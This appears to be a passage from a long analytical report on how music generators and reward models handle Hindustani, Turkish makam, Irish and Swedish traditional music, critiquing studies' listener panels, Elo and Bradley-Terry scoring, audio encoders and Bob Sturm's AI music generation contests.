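Mehta and colleagues began by surveying 152 papers that introduced music datasets, which together held over a million hours of music. Non-Western music made up 5.7% of the hours. By the paper's regional breakdown, South Asian music accounts for about 0.9% and Middle Eastern music for 0.4%. The paper calls the other 94% Western, but this includes East Asian music, which is about a quarter of the total.

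The researchers then tried to adapt two open generators, MusicGen and Mustango, to the two traditions. They added an adapter to each generator, a small network with about 0.1% as many adjustable weights as the generator, and trained only the adapter. The training data were 19 hours of Hindustani recordings and 97 hours of makam, with prompts built from each recording's catalogue entry.

The prompts have weaknesses that matter to anyone who knows the music. The Hindustani prompts included the raga, instruments and tempo (medium or slow), but not the tala. One of the three makam prompts printed as examples contains "Aksak makam" and "Hicaz usul", which is backwards, since Aksak is a rhythm and Hicaz is a makam. Another also lists Aksak as a makam. If the listeners saw prompts with these errors, no clip could have matched them.

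For the listening test, the researchers wrote 30 prompts per tradition. A third repeated combinations from the training data, a third combined familiar elements in new ways, and a third mixed the tradition with another genre, such as electronic dance music. Listeners heard two anonymous ten-second clips and answered five questions. The first was "Overall, which piece do you like more?" The others asked which clip better captured the instruments, the melodic line or scale, and the rhythm or tempo, and which was more creative. The melody and rhythm questions come closest to an authenticity judgement.

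Mehta and colleagues describe the listeners as avid followers of the music who know its nuances but are not professional musicians. Three of the four came from India and one from Uzbekistan, so neither makam listener came from Turkey and at least one came from India. Mehta and colleagues don't explain how the two makam listeners had learned about the music.

### The listeners and the automatic measure

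The automatic measure is the Fréchet audio distance. A network turns every clip into a list of numbers, and the measure compares their average and spread in the generated clips and in real recordings. A lower distance means the two sets are more alike. The table shows this distance beside Elo ratings, which the researchers calculated from the listeners' answers to the overall question.

| Generator | Hindustani: distance | Hindustani: rating | Makam: distance | Makam: rating |
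|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen, untuned | 40.05 | 1525 | 39.65 | 1539 |
| MusicGen, tuned | 40.04 | 1448 | 39.68 | 1597 |
| Mustango, untuned | 6.36 | 1449 | 8.65 | 1527 |
| Mustango, tuned | 5.18 | 1577 | 2.57 | 1337 |

On makam, tuning cut Mustango's distance from 8.65 to 2.57, by far the best result of the four, but the listeners rated the tuned version last. It scored 190 points below the untuned version, which under the Elo formula means the untuned version would win about 75% of comparisons between the two.

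The listeners' ratings and the distance from real recordings agreed better on Hindustani music, where tuning improved Mustango by both measures. But the listeners preferred untuned MusicGen to untuned Mustango, although MusicGen's output was six times as far from the real recordings.

The mismatch may arise partly because the distance compares whole sets of clips, so a generator can match the instruments and room sound of Turkish recordings on average while its melodies leave the makam. Mehta and colleagues also warn that the network behind the measure may never have learned these genres.

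The paper contradicts itself on the Hindustani ranking, placing tuned Mustango ahead of every other model but then stating that untuned MusicGen beat it. The published ratings support the first claim, with tuned Mustango at 1577 and untuned MusicGen at 1525. The second claim probably refers to untuned Mustango, which untuned MusicGen did outscore.

Even so, the order of the top two is uncertain because listeners never compared tuned Mustango directly with untuned MusicGen. The paper's design included only four of the six possible pairings. Each tradition's ratings rest on 135 judgements. Four straight wins over an equally rated opponent would open a gap of about 56 points, so I wouldn't read much into tuned MusicGen's 58-point lead over its untuned version on makam.

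Mehta and colleagues also summarise the gains as 8% for Mustango on Hindustani music and 4% for MusicGen on makam. These percentages are meaningless because Elo ratings, like Bradley-Terry scores, have no fixed zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged but reduce Mustango's gain from 8% or 9% to about 5%.

The separate questions are more informative. Tuned Mustango beat its untuned version by 214 points on Hindustani melody and by 128 on overall liking. On makam, tuning raised MusicGen's rating for liking but lowered it for melody, from 1597 to 1570, and for rhythm, from 1622 to 1570. If those small differences are real, listeners liked the tuned clips more but found them less faithful to the prompt. A score fitted only to liking would favor the tuned clips, even though every vote came from someone who knew the music.

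### When two insiders disagree

Before splitting up the work, both listeners for each tradition judged the same 36 pairs. The table gives their agreement as a kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement). Only opposite preferences count as disagreement, so a tie counts as agreement with any judgment.

| Question | Hindustani | Makam |
|---|---|---|
| Overall liking | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Instruments | 0.89 | 0.61 |
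| Melody | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Rhythm | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Creativity | 0.02 | 0.39 |

The paper doesn't state the chance level of agreement, but its values for each type of prompt are consistent with 68%, the rate for two people picking at random from the five possible answers. If that is the chance level, the two Hindustani listeners preferred opposite clips about 19% of the time on overall liking and 31% on creativity. For the makam listeners, the figures were about 14% and 20%.

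Some of this disagreement may be noise. A ten-second clip is too short to judge much of a raga, and one cycle of a slow tala can last longer than that. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the short clips explain the low agreement on Hindustani rhythm. Nobody judged the same pairs twice, so the data can't show whether listeners disagreed because they were inconsistent or because they had different standards.

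After this round, the researchers asked each pair of listeners to discuss their disagreements about instruments and rhythm and mark those items again. Discussion is a sensible way to catch a misheard instrument, but if one listener defers to the other on a matter of taste, the final data show agreement that didn't exist. The listeners did not re-mark creativity, where they agreed least. In the second round, only one person judged each new pair, so that person's taste decided the result.

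Hindustani musicians train in lineages called gharanas, which differ in style, so a score for "Hindustani listeners" is also a pooled score. Pooling several gharanas could hide a smaller one's judgement, just as a global score hides the whole tradition's.

Two people are also too few to show what most of a community thinks. Suppose 70% of makam listeners would prefer clip A. Two listeners chosen at random would disagree 42% of the time, and both would choose B 9% of the time. A larger panel reduces this error but not the real differences of opinion. The same is true of panels of traditional musicians, such as those who have judged machine-made Irish and Swedish tunes.

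### Clips that nobody offered

Insiders can only vote on the clips they hear. The Borda examples showed that adding a clip can reorder the others, but leaving out the clip that insiders would have chosen is also a problem. If a listener hears two pop songs with a sitar in them, the vote records which pop song the listener prefers, and the reward model learns from that.

Solak, Grötschla and colleagues studied how often this might happen in *Bias Beyond Borders* (2025). They collected the musical styles of about 9,300 artists from 79 countries and had four commercial generators, Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion, make songs in each style. They then compared the 73,000 generated songs with real recordings by the same artists, using distances like the one in *Music for All*.

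Generated songs in South Asian and African styles were generally much further from the real recordings than those in North American styles. With one of the networks used to measure distance, the gap was larger for Suno (14.9 for Southern Asia and 6.6 for Northern America) than for Udio (7.2 and 5.8).

Solak and colleagues also checked whether generated songs in the six regional genres with the worst results were closer to real pop and rock than to real songs in their own genre. Mureka's songs were closer to pop and rock in five of the six. Suno's opera and ghazals were closer to real pop than to real opera and ghazals. A ghazal is a poem in couplets, which South Asian singers often set to a melody drawn from a raga.

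Like the makam distances, this evidence depends on networks that may represent ghazals poorly. Many ghazal recordings are old, so a clean modern sound alone could place a generated song closer to pop. Solak and colleagues did have people confirm the drift by ear, but only in examples chosen to illustrate it. The generators date from early to mid 2025, and Suno has since moved from version 4 to version 6.

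The drift can be subtler than a change of genre. *MazzikaAI* (2026) describes a system that writes detailed prompts for Arabic maqam, a relative of the Turkish makam. The system prompted a general-purpose music generator to use a half-flat second note, a pitch midway between two piano keys. The melody leaned towards that pitch but never settled on it as a stable note of the scale. Listeners comparing two such clips could choose the one that came closer to it, but neither clip would have the right scale.

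Training data are one likely cause. In *Who Gets Heard?*, Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) point out that datasets often file whole traditions under "world" and rarely record a piece's region or performance context. A generator trained on such labels is unlikely to learn what separates one tradition from another.

Collecting more votes helps only slowly when generators rarely produce idiomatic music. If a generator makes an idiomatic alap one time in a hundred, about 2% of pairs contain one. That is about one pair among the 67 traditional-music battles in the earlier Music Arena calculation, and it would help only if a listener who knows the tradition judged it.

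Clips that the generator hardly ever makes are also hard to promote through tuning. Kim and colleagues report that TuneJury's scores for its training clips mostly fall between −2 and +2. Suppose an idiomatic alap scores +2 and everything else −2. In the idealised account of tuning with β = 1, the alap's odds rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A clip that the generator made once in a hundred tries would then appear 36% of the time, but a one-in-a-million clip would appear only once in about 18,000 tries, and a clip with zero probability would stay at zero.

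Voters can signal the problem if the page lets them reject both clips, but developers often lose this information. TuneJury's training data omit "both bad" votes, and *Music for All* counted "none" as a draw, the same as two equally good clips. A developer could instead treat frequent rejections on alap prompts as a sign that the generator needs work. Including a sitar player's recording among the candidates would also give listeners who know the tradition a clip worth choosing.

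### What the encoder cannot tell apart

Even if the candidates include a good alap and listeners who know the tradition vote for it, the reward model must be able to distinguish it from the alternatives. Kim and colleagues compared six music scorers, including TuneJury, CMI-RM and SongEval's own, all built on frozen pretrained networks called encoders.

Suppose two clips differ only in that one holds the correct pitch for its makam and the other plays the nearest piano note. If the encoder gives both the same numbers, then

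score(clip 1) = h(numbers) = score(clip 2),

where h is the trained part. The predicted vote is 50% whatever h is. If every listener in the world chose the first clip, each vote would still add ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss, and no training could reduce it. Telling the model which community the listener belongs to wouldn't help either, because each community's score would also be the same for both clips.

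Exact matches are probably rare. More often the numbers will differ slightly, and the scorer will need many votes to learn that the difference matters, as with the near-identical clips in the unanimity example. The severity of this problem depends on what information encoders preserve.

#### Pitch

Many encoders, including CLAP, which supplies some of TuneJury's numbers, start from a mel spectrogram, which sorts sound into frequency bands spaced according to 1940s studies of Western listeners. In *Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations*, Chauhan and Pundhir (2026) trained otherwise identical networks on mel bands and on constant-Q bands, which are evenly spaced in musical pitch. Both identified over 91% of semitones, the smallest step on a piano. For quarter-tones, which are half that size, accuracy was 67.4% with mel bands and 84.2% with constant-Q bands.

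The fall in quarter-tone accuracy that Chauhan and Pundhir report means that mel bands make fine pitch harder to learn, though not impossible. This is better evidence than their theory that pitches within one mel band become indistinguishable, which their own results suggest is too strong. Near 400 Hz their bands are 71 Hz apart and a semitone spans only 24 Hz, yet the mel version recognised semitones well, presumably because bands overlap and overtones give further clues. MERT, TuneJury's other audio encoder, may suffer less because it works from the raw sound wave and learned partly by reconstructing a constant-Q spectrogram.

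#### Raga and makam

In *Universal Music Representations?*, Papaioannou, Benetos and Potamianos (2025) tested five encoders, including the version of MERT in TuneJury. They froze each encoder and trained a small network on top to predict catalogue tags. TuneJury learns from votes in much the same way. Their main measure is the chance that the network ranks a clip with a given tag above a clip without it, so guessing gives 50%.

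That version of MERT scored about 90% on two Western collections, 84.2% on Hindustani music and 77.7% on Carnatic music, the classical tradition of southern India. A version of CLAP trained only on music scored 80.1% on one of the Western collections and 61.5% on Carnatic music. The collections have different tags, so some of the gap may arise because some tags are harder to predict. Comparing models on the same collection avoids this problem. On Hindustani music, an older network about a hundredth of MERT's size, trained from scratch on that collection, scored 84.8%, slightly more than MERT.

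The encoders do pick up some features of these traditions, however. The best of them set new records on five of the six collections, including all four non-Western ones. But the Indian tags cover instruments and forms as well as ragas and talas, so an encoder that recognises a sitar can score well without identifying the raga.

A test on ragas alone is less encouraging. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover*, grouped clips from 12 Hindustani ragas by the similarity of their encoder numbers. A small network trained on raga labels produced better groups than MERT on every measure. This shows that MERT's numbers aren't arranged by raga, so a scorer has more to learn from its votes. MERT may still contain the information, since the small network had the advantage of training on those same ragas. Recognising the scale isn't enough, because some ragas share their notes and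 differ only in ornament and phrasing.

#### Rhythmic cycles

A clip in a seven-beat cycle can have the same drums and tempo as one in an eight-beat cycle. TuneJury averages MERT's numbers over the whole clip, which could blur the difference between the two cycles. The average may preserve some of that difference, since MERT's numbers for each moment also reflect the surrounding music, but nobody seems to have tested TuneJury on such clips.

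Programs that find the beat and the start of each cycle provide related evidence. Prabhu (2025), in *Revisiting Meter Tracking in Carnatic Music using Deep Learning Approaches*, explains that such programs often use chord changes to find the first beat of a bar, and Carnatic music has no chords. Modern networks trained mostly on Western music didn't always outperform an older statistical method on Carnatic recordings. After further training on Carnatic music, they matched or surpassed it, so a network can evidently learn the cycle from the sound.

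#### Machine listeners

General-purpose AI models that judge music can make the same kinds of mistake. In *UniVerse*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro misidentified a recording of the raga Abhogi as Todi, and described the mixed rhythms of a piece by the Yi people of Yunnan as a steady four beats to the bar. When the prompt mentioned Chinese music, a raga recording was labelled as using a Chinese five-note scale. Zhou and colleagues then trained two open models on dialogues about music in 36 languages. The models' scores improved, but they still struggled with fine acoustic detail. One of them, Qwen3-Omni, was the source of CMI-RM's 110,000 machine-made votes.

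#### Retraining the encoder

Developers can improve an encoder without collecting votes. Kanatas, Papaioannou and Potamianos (2025), in *CultureMERT*, continued training a smaller version of MERT on 650 hours of Turkish, Indian and Greek recordings. The network learns by filling in hidden stretches of sound, so it needs no labels. On the same tagging test, its score rose from 83.2% to 89.6% for makam and from 82.4% to 88.2% for Hindustani music, but barely changed for Western music.

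The gain from the extra training may be smaller than it looks. Papaioannou and colleagues had measured the same starting network at 88.2% on makam and 86.6% on Hindustani music, using a different method to read out its numbers. The extra training raises the scores less than two points above those figures, so a developer might get much of the benefit just by changing the readout method for the starting network. Kanatas and colleagues also caution that the training uses a frozen program to convert sound into discrete codes, and that this program was trained on Western music.

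In the 12-raga test, the small network also beat this retrained encoder on every measure. Its advantage came from experts' raga labels for each recording. Such labels give an encoder information that votes between two clips rarely contain, and musicians can agree on a recording's raga even when they disagree about which performance is better.

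## Irish and Swedish tunes judged by musicians of the tradition

Musicians can agree that a tune belongs to their tradition and still disagree about whether it is any good. Bob Sturm, who studies AI and music at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, has run a series of contests in which musicians judge belonging and quality separately. Teams build programs that generate traditional dance tunes. A panel rejects the tunes that don't belong, scores the others, and then meets to decide whether any of them deserves a prize.

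The judges assess the tunes without voting on pairs. The programs generate notation instead of sound, so the judges can read each tune and play it on their own instruments.

### Three contests

The 2020 contest was for double jigs, Irish dance tunes in 6/8 time. *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2020* (Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, 2021) reports six entries and a benchmark. The 2021 contest was for the slängpolska, a Swedish dance in triple time. *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2021* (Sturm, 2022) describes that year's five judges as professional musicians and experts in the style.

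*The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2022* (Sturm, 2023) covers the third contest, which was for Irish reels, with two beats to the bar and eight bars to a part. The four judges from 2020 returned: Jennikel Andersson, Kevin Glackin, Henrik Norbeck and Paudie O'Connor. Two are Irish and two Swedish, so nationality is again a poor indicator of who knows the music.

| | 2020: double jigs | 2021: slängpolskor | 2022: reels |
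|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Entries, with benchmark | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tunes judged per entry | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Grounds for rejection | Copying, rhythm, pitch range, mode or accidentals | Copying, metre, rhythm | Copying, rhythm, mode or accidentals |
| Marked from 1 to 5 | Melody, structure, playability, memorability, interest | Danceability, style, form, playability | Structure, melody |

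The original rules, set out in the Joint Conference on AI Music Creativity's *AI Music Generation Challenge 2020* (2020), required each team to submit 10,000 jigs. The organisers drew five at random, so a team couldn't rely on one good tune from a poor generator. Two judges assessed each jig. In the later contests, every judge saw every tune, and each team chose one of its ten tunes.

In the Irish contests, the judges asked whether a tune was characteristic of the 365 double jigs or 350 reels in the collection that Francis O'Neill published in Chicago in 1907. This is a much narrower standard than whether the tune sounds Irish.

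The 2020 rules include sample sheets on which a judge assessed ten jigs by folk-rnn, a neural network that Sturm and colleagues had trained on Irish tunes. One jig passed all the first-stage checks with the remark "One bad 'mistake' bar, but I guess I'll let it pass". The judge then gave it the lowest mark for melody, structure, memorability and interest, and commented "What a mess!" So a tune can pass the first stage without being good, and one that fails may still be quite enjoyable as some other kind of music.

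### The prizes and the dancers

*Tradformer* (Casini and Sturm, 2022) reports that folk-rnn generated the winning jigs in 2020. One judge later said that year's entries had been "either plagiarism or weird stuff", and another recalled a note in the winning jig so bad that the panel changed it.

The 2021 panel awarded three first prizes and two second prizes. Four of the five prize tunes came from Tradformer, a network that Luca Casini had trained on Irish tunes and then adapted with 593 slängpolskor. Tradformer got 88 As and 3 Fs out of 200 possible grades (ten tunes, five judges and four qualities). The benchmark, a version of folk-rnn adapted to Scandinavian tunes, got 42 As and 13 Fs. Sturm ran the contest and co-wrote the Tradformer paper, but the judges didn't know which program had made which tune.

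Sturm (2022) announced the prizes in *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2021 Stages 2 & 3 results* and reported that six of the nine tunes drawn at random from Tradformer's collection were among the judges' favourites. A few judges said they would gladly add some of the tunes to their own repertoire. One thought some sounded a little British.

In October 2022, two of the judges played the five prize tunes several times for a group of dancers. Seventeen dancers voted by dropping two beans each into five numbered bottles. *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2021*, which Sturm posted on GitHub (boblsturm, 2021), reports that the first-prize tunes got 9, 8 and 6 beans and the second-prize tunes got 6 and 5.

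The dancers' order fits the judges' order, but 34 beans dropped at random would be split at least this unevenly about four times in five. The dancers heard only tunes that the panel had accepted and praised, so their vote doesn't show whether they would have rejected the tunes the judges rejected or preferred some of them.

In 2022 the judges considered 50 reels and rejected two as copies of existing tunes. Reel 507, by a team called Clare, won first prize. One judge wrote "Excellent! Everything right!" and had suspected plagiarism because the tune was so good. Reels 267 and 979 shared second prize.

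### How far the judges agreed

The 2022 judges disagreed even about which reels to reject. Judge D made 17 rejections for rhythm or mode and judge C made nine, both more than A or B. When the judges met, they found that A and B had considered how someone might play each tune and forgiven small faults that a player would correct, while C and D had judged the tunes more strictly as written.

Before the meeting, A, C and D had each listed five favourites, and B, who misread the instructions, had listed two. A and C shared three reels, and D shared two with each of them. Two people each choosing five of the 48 original reels at random would share about half a reel on average, so these three judges agreed much more than expected by chance. Still, seven of the eleven listed reels were on only one list, and none was on all four.

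The judges' discussion changed the ranking. Reels 507 and 646 had each been on three lists and would have tied for first on a simple count, but 646 won nothing. One judge thought its second part had a touch of the James Last Orchestra, an easy-listening band, and others found it gimmicky or a little embarrassing, though Judge A pointed out that some tunes from Donegal have similar features. The two reels that shared second prize had each been on only one list before the discussion.

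Some of the disagreement came from how the tunes were presented. Judge D had written that 979 wasn't danceable, but had been put off by how the computer played the pickup, the notes before the first full bar. When Sturm replayed it without those notes, D "would put it very high". Judge B loved 267 and thought it improved the more one played it, especially on the accordion. A and D came to like it too, but C would "absolutely not vote for this tune". That looks like a real difference in taste, since it remained after the judges, who had all studied the reel, argued about it. Judge A was also inconsistent, answering "Oh I did! Well not today" when reminded of having nominated reel 24.

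A fitted score would treat all of these as the same kind of dissent, but the discussion showed how they differed. The discussion could also have led some judges to defer to others, as with the Hindustani and makam listeners, although C evidently didn't.

The four judges spent a combined 23 hours on the 50 reels before they met, or about seven minutes per judge per reel. At that rate, 300,000 judgements, the number of votes collected for MusicRL, would take about 34,500 hours. Marking requires fewer judgements than comparing, since a judge marks 50 tunes but would need 1,225 votes to cover every pair.

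### Can a Bradley-Terry score imitate a veto?

Suppose someone asks a generator for a slängpolska and it produces three jigs. Listeners prefer one jig to each of the others by 4 to 1. That jig gets the highest Borda and Bradley-Terry scores, even though none of the three is a slängpolska.

Suppose the generator had instead produced three real slängpolskor and the votes had been the same. The fitted scores would be identical, but the right response would be to return the winner from this set and nothing from the first. Any rule that uses only the votes must treat both sets alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

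A score can help separate acceptable tunes from unacceptable ones if the candidates include both. Musicians asked which tune is the better slängpolska will presumably choose any real one over any jig. Fitting the scores to these choices lowers the jigs' scores until the penalty on large scores stops them from falling further. The highest-scoring tune will then be acceptable whenever at least one candidate is.

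Even this can fail in a network that adds up features of the music. Suppose it awards up to 4 points for melody and sound, and subtracts 3 for the wrong metre. A superb jig then scores 1 and beats a dull slängpolska that scores 0.5. To rule out every tune in the wrong metre, the deduction must exceed the largest lead a tune can gain from its other features. The network could learn a larger deduction from votes comparing superb jigs with dull slängpolskor, provided the voters are judging the form. If they vote for whatever they enjoy, the network may learn no deduction.

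The missing label is a yes or no for each tune, from someone who knows the form: is this a slängpolska? A developer could add it to the Bradley-Terry model by treating "no prize" as an extra contestant with a score of zero. A tune that a judge accepts has beaten "no prize", and a tune that a judge rejects has lost to it, so

P(a judge accepts x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r_x)).

The scale now has a meaningful zero, and most judges would reject a tune that scores below it. Music Arena's "both are bad" button collects similar information, but only for pairs in which both clips fail. When a visitor picks a winner, the vote doesn't show whether the winner was acceptable.

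One number per tune is still too few if people enjoy music that they would reject. One of the 2021 judges called a tune "Disturbing but fun", which would be hard to record as a single number. If 95% of judges accept a slängpolska and 5% accept a jig, their scores must be +2.94 and −2.94, and the model predicts that the jig would win 0.3% of comparisons between them. If listeners prefer the jig 70% of the time, no pair of scores fits both the acceptance rates and the preference. The model needs two outputs, one for acceptance and one for preference. The developer can then return the best-liked tune among those that pass, or nothing if none does.

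The acceptance question also has to be put to musicians of the tradition. If outsiders answer as well, and accept any tune played on a fiddle, the pooled acceptance rate will have the same defect as a pooled score. Even when only insiders judge, someone has to decide how many rejections exclude a tune. Suppose each of four judges mistakenly rejects one good tune in ten, independently of the others. If one rejection excludes a tune, the panel excludes 34% of the good tunes. If two are required, it excludes about 5%, but it also accepts tunes that only one judge recognised as wrong.

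Casini and Sturm added a filter to Tradformer's entry because the contest had a rejection stage. The filter checked all generated tunes against fixed conditions, such as the right number of notes in each bar, and rejected about a tenth of them. The lowest-scoring tunes that passed were all too repetitive. The filter had missed the repeats because of slight variations between bars.

Fixed rules can also be too strict for a living tradition. The network sometimes wrote sections of odd length, but such sections were more common in the Swedish tunes it had learned from. On the sample sheets from 2020, one jig passed despite having last bars of the wrong length, because O'Neill's book contains the same mistake. A musician knows which irregularities the tradition tolerates, and a developer who bought yes-or-no labels from musicians would be paying for that knowledge.

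### Programs that judged the reels

Teams in the 2022 contest could also enter an artificial judge, which had to reject or mark the same 50 reels the panel judged. Only Clare entered one. Its program looked for copied passages, marked melody by the probability a statistical model gave the notes, and marked structure by comparing parts of the tune with each other. Sturm added two simple programs for comparison. One gave a reel 3 for both melody and structure if its layout of bars occurred in O'Neill's reels and 1 if it didn't, and the other gave random marks.

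All three programs detected one of the two copied reels and missed the other. Clare's program also rejected eight reels for rhythm. According to Sturm's GitHub page for the contest, boblsturm (2022), *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2022*, five of these rejections were correct and three were false alarms. The table gives each program's average error in the marks.

| Program | Structure | Melody |
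|---|---|---|
| Clare | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 3 if O'Neill has the layout, otherwise 1 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Random marks | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Sturm concludes that Clare's program was clearly the best. Its average error over both qualities was the lowest, at 0.49, compared with 0.60 for the program that gave 3s and 1s. All of that advantage came from structure, which largely means having eight bars with the notes in the right places. On melody, it did no better than a program that ignored the melody when marking it.

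Sturm's method also makes the errors smaller, because it compares each program's mark with the closest judge's mark. If the judges gave a reel 2, 3, 4 and 5, a program could give any of those marks and have no error. Each program's average covers only the reels it hadn't rejected, which was 40 for Clare's and 47 for the one with the fixed marks.

This tested what a program can infer from the tunes, and a melody's probability may be a poor guide to its quality. A reel made entirely of likely phrases could resemble tune 428, which Judge A said had nothing really wrong with it but was "a bit bland". A model trained on the judges' own marks might do better, but 50 reels with at most four sets of marks each would be very little training data.

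### Thirteen musicians compare pairs

Insiders can also compare pairs of tunes for authenticity, as the Hindustani and makam listeners compared pairs for melody and rhythm. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TunesFormer*, asked thirteen Irish musicians to compare tunes from The Session, a website where players share transcriptions, with tunes that four programs had generated by continuing two opening bars. The questions included which tune better represented the distinctive characteristics of Irish traditional music and which was more engaging. A program received one point when a musician chose its tune and half a point when the musician had no preference.

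Wu and colleagues published the results as averages, which fit thirteen answers for each program and question. In points out of 13, they are:

| Program | Authenticity | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| RWKV | 5.5 | 6 |
| TunesFormer | 6 | 4.5 |

A program whose tunes seemed as authentic as the human ones would average 6.5 points, so TunesFormer and GPT-2 fell half a point short. With thirteen answers, the margin of error is up to about 3.5 points either way, so the test can't distinguish the programs from each other or from human composers on authenticity. As sometimes happened with makam, the best program for authenticity wasn't the best for engagement, but here too the difference could easily be chance.

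The design has a clear advantage over an arena that compares only generators, because every contest includes a tune that players had shared, which gives the scores a reference point in real repertoire. With the human tunes set at zero, the Bradley-Terry scores for authenticity are −0.15 for TunesFormer and −0.64 for the LSTM. However, musicians had no way to reject both tunes. If they thought neither was Irish, they could only pick one or answer "no preference".

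Wu and colleagues also told the musicians to skip any melody they already knew, which stops people from favouring familiar tunes. But if a program copied a well-known reel, the musicians who recognised it would presumably have skipped it, whereas Sturm's judges would have rejected it.

### Who made the tune

All of these judges assessed the notes, but for some musicians, whether a tune is traditional also depends on who made it and how it was handed on. *Reframing 'Aura'* (Huang and Sturm, 2021) considers authenticity in Irish music from the perspectives of the music's source, the music itself, and the person who receives it. A score computed from audio can directly reflect only the music itself.

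Sturm learned how much a tune's source can matter by taking 46 accordion lessons with O'Connor, one of his judges. *Beyond Diverse Datasets* (Huang, Holzapfel and colleagues, 2023) reports that when O'Connor taught a tune, he often said where and from whom he had heard it, and sometimes who had taught that person. One of O'Connor's own teachers, Johnny O'Leary, had learned from the fiddler Padraig O'Keeffe, who had learned from Tom Billy Murphy, a fiddler active in the early 1900s.

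If two recordings sound exactly alike, any score computed from the sound alone must be the same for both, even if one reel was handed down through these players and the other was written by a program. A better encoder wouldn't help, because the difference is in the tunes' history. That history is hidden context, like the voter's community.

The 2018 album *Let's Have Another Gan Ainm* comes close to this thought experiment. Professional musicians recorded it, and 20 of its 31 tunes came from folk-rnn's output, mostly with light changes. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Can AI be music to our ears* describes how critics received copies with an invented story on the sleeve, which credited the tunes to a family called Ó Conaill. AI Art Online's *Bob L. Sturm* reports that the reviews were very positive and that no critic called the music uncharacteristic. One critic wrote that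 the unnamed jigs, reels and airs "thoroughly deserve their inclusion".

So the tunes passed as idiomatic, with help from the skilled players who chose and adjusted them. The false family history may also have helped. The researchers revealed the truth in August 2018, which gave listeners a reason to change their minds about the album but would not have changed a score based on the audio.

#### Does belief about the composer change liking?

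In *AI Composer Bias*, Shank, Stefanik and colleagues (2022) found that people liked classical excerpts less when told that an AI had composed them. Telling people this made no difference with electronic music, possibly because they already expect it to sound machine-made.

Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, review this research and find mixed results for listeners in general. In their own experiment with 178 people, attitude towards AI was the best predictor of how much someone liked AI-generated music. A reward model fitted to listeners' votes could therefore partly measure their attitude towards AI.

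*Investigating the Relationship Between Liking and Belief in AI Authorship* (Déguernel, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, 2022), which Stammer and colleagues cite, found evidence of bias among people who play Irish music. The players suspected that a machine had written a tune when it was too repetitive, had a rigid structure or moved in untypical ways. They associated human composers with variation, ornament and tunes that suit an instrument.

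Those features also make a tune good or bad by the tradition's own standards. A player may dislike a tune because a machine seems to have written it, or suspect a machine because the tune is poor. The experiment by Shank and colleagues separates these two effects by changing only the label, but it didn't use traditional music. A reward model can learn to predict suspicion to the extent that the suspicion comes from audible faults.

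#### Objections from The Session

Players sometimes object to how generated tunes sound and sometimes to generating them at all. Sturm and Ben-Tal put more than 35,000 synthesised folk-rnn tunes on a streaming site and announced it on the forum of The Session, the source of the training data. Most replies were critical. A user called hnorbeck, presumably the Henrik Norbeck who later judged the jigs and reels, found the results "rather dull", and another thought the melodies weird. A better generator could resolve both complaints, and the 2022 judges found an "incredible" improvement over 2020.

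Other forum users raised objections that better melodies wouldn't resolve. Huang and colleagues quote one who asked the researchers to explain how the work would contribute to Irish traditional music, and another who thought it "reckless to send 3,000 machine-created [tunes] into the world". They accept much of this criticism, including that the project drew its value from a community and gave little back. *Parsing Musical Structure to Enable Meaningful Variations* (2025) notes that The Session has since banned AI-generated tunes.

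In 2022 the judges also chose between titles for the best reels, and Sturm's titles won 22 votes to one for the programs' titles. But Sturm had named the winning reel after a winter in an Irish town, and judges who could agree on the reel had quite different knowledge of Ireland. A Swedish judge gave the title ten points, while the Irish judges explained that the town had a dreary reputation and that the name would be an insult.

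#### Scoring the idiom anyway

Huang and colleagues argue that a generated tune can start to become traditional through a "process of authentication", in which a musician takes it up and gives it a history. They also doubt that millions of fake jigs could threaten a practice that people mostly learn by ear and that summer schools and government support help sustain. O'Connor has said he feels neither offended nor threatened by the research. On this view, a score for idiom has a modest use in finding the few tunes in a large pile that are worth a musician's time.

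The Bradley-Terry formula suits this use because a fixed objection to machines cancels out. Suppose a listener's opinion of a tune is its idiom, i, minus a deduction, p, because a program wrote it. Between two generated tunes,

(i_A − p) − (i_B − p) = i_A − i_B,

so the vote depends on idiom alone, however large p is. A fiddler who would never perform a generated reel can still judge which of two is closer to a real one.

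The deduction for machine origin no longer cancels when one candidate is a human recording and the voter knows it. A developer can hide the origins, as Wu and colleagues did, and collect votes on idiom alone, but the score then leaves out origin, which voters may care about. To include it, the developer would need truthful documentation of each recording's origin and would have to give that origin to the model as a separate input.

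The cancellation also assumes that the fiddler agrees to vote. Sturm's judges knew that every tune came from a computer and took the job anyway, so their marks reflect the views of insiders willing to consider such music. Musicians who reject it on principle are unlikely to join a panel, so collecting more votes from those who do join won't capture the objectors' opinion. The objectors dispute whether generated tunes should be admitted at all, a question The Session settled by banning such tunes.

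## Reward models that keep groups of listeners apart

Even if musicians agree to vote, a reward model has to keep their votes distinct from everyone else's, and no released music reward model seems to do this. TuneJury, built by Kim and colleagues, scores a clip and its prompt. The reward model in *CMI-RewardBench* also accepts lyrics and a reference recording, but neither model takes information about the listener. In November 2025, Herremans and Roy listed culturally aware frameworks among the things that research on musical preferences still needed. Most reward models that do separate groups are for text, and researchers have often tested them on simulated users.

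The designs differ in what the developer must record with each vote.

| Recorded with each vote | Design | Output for a clip |
|---|---|---|
| The voter's community | Separate scores, or a shared score plus a correction | One score per community |
| An anonymous voter number | Mixture of scores | A few scores, with the share of listeners each one fits |
| An anonymous voter number | Weighted sum or latent vector | One score per listener |
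| Nothing about the voter | Distributional preference learning | A range of scores |

### When the developer knows each voter's community

The simplest design fits one Bradley-Terry model per community. Write r_g for the score of community g, and S(d) for 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) as before. A vote by a member of g adds

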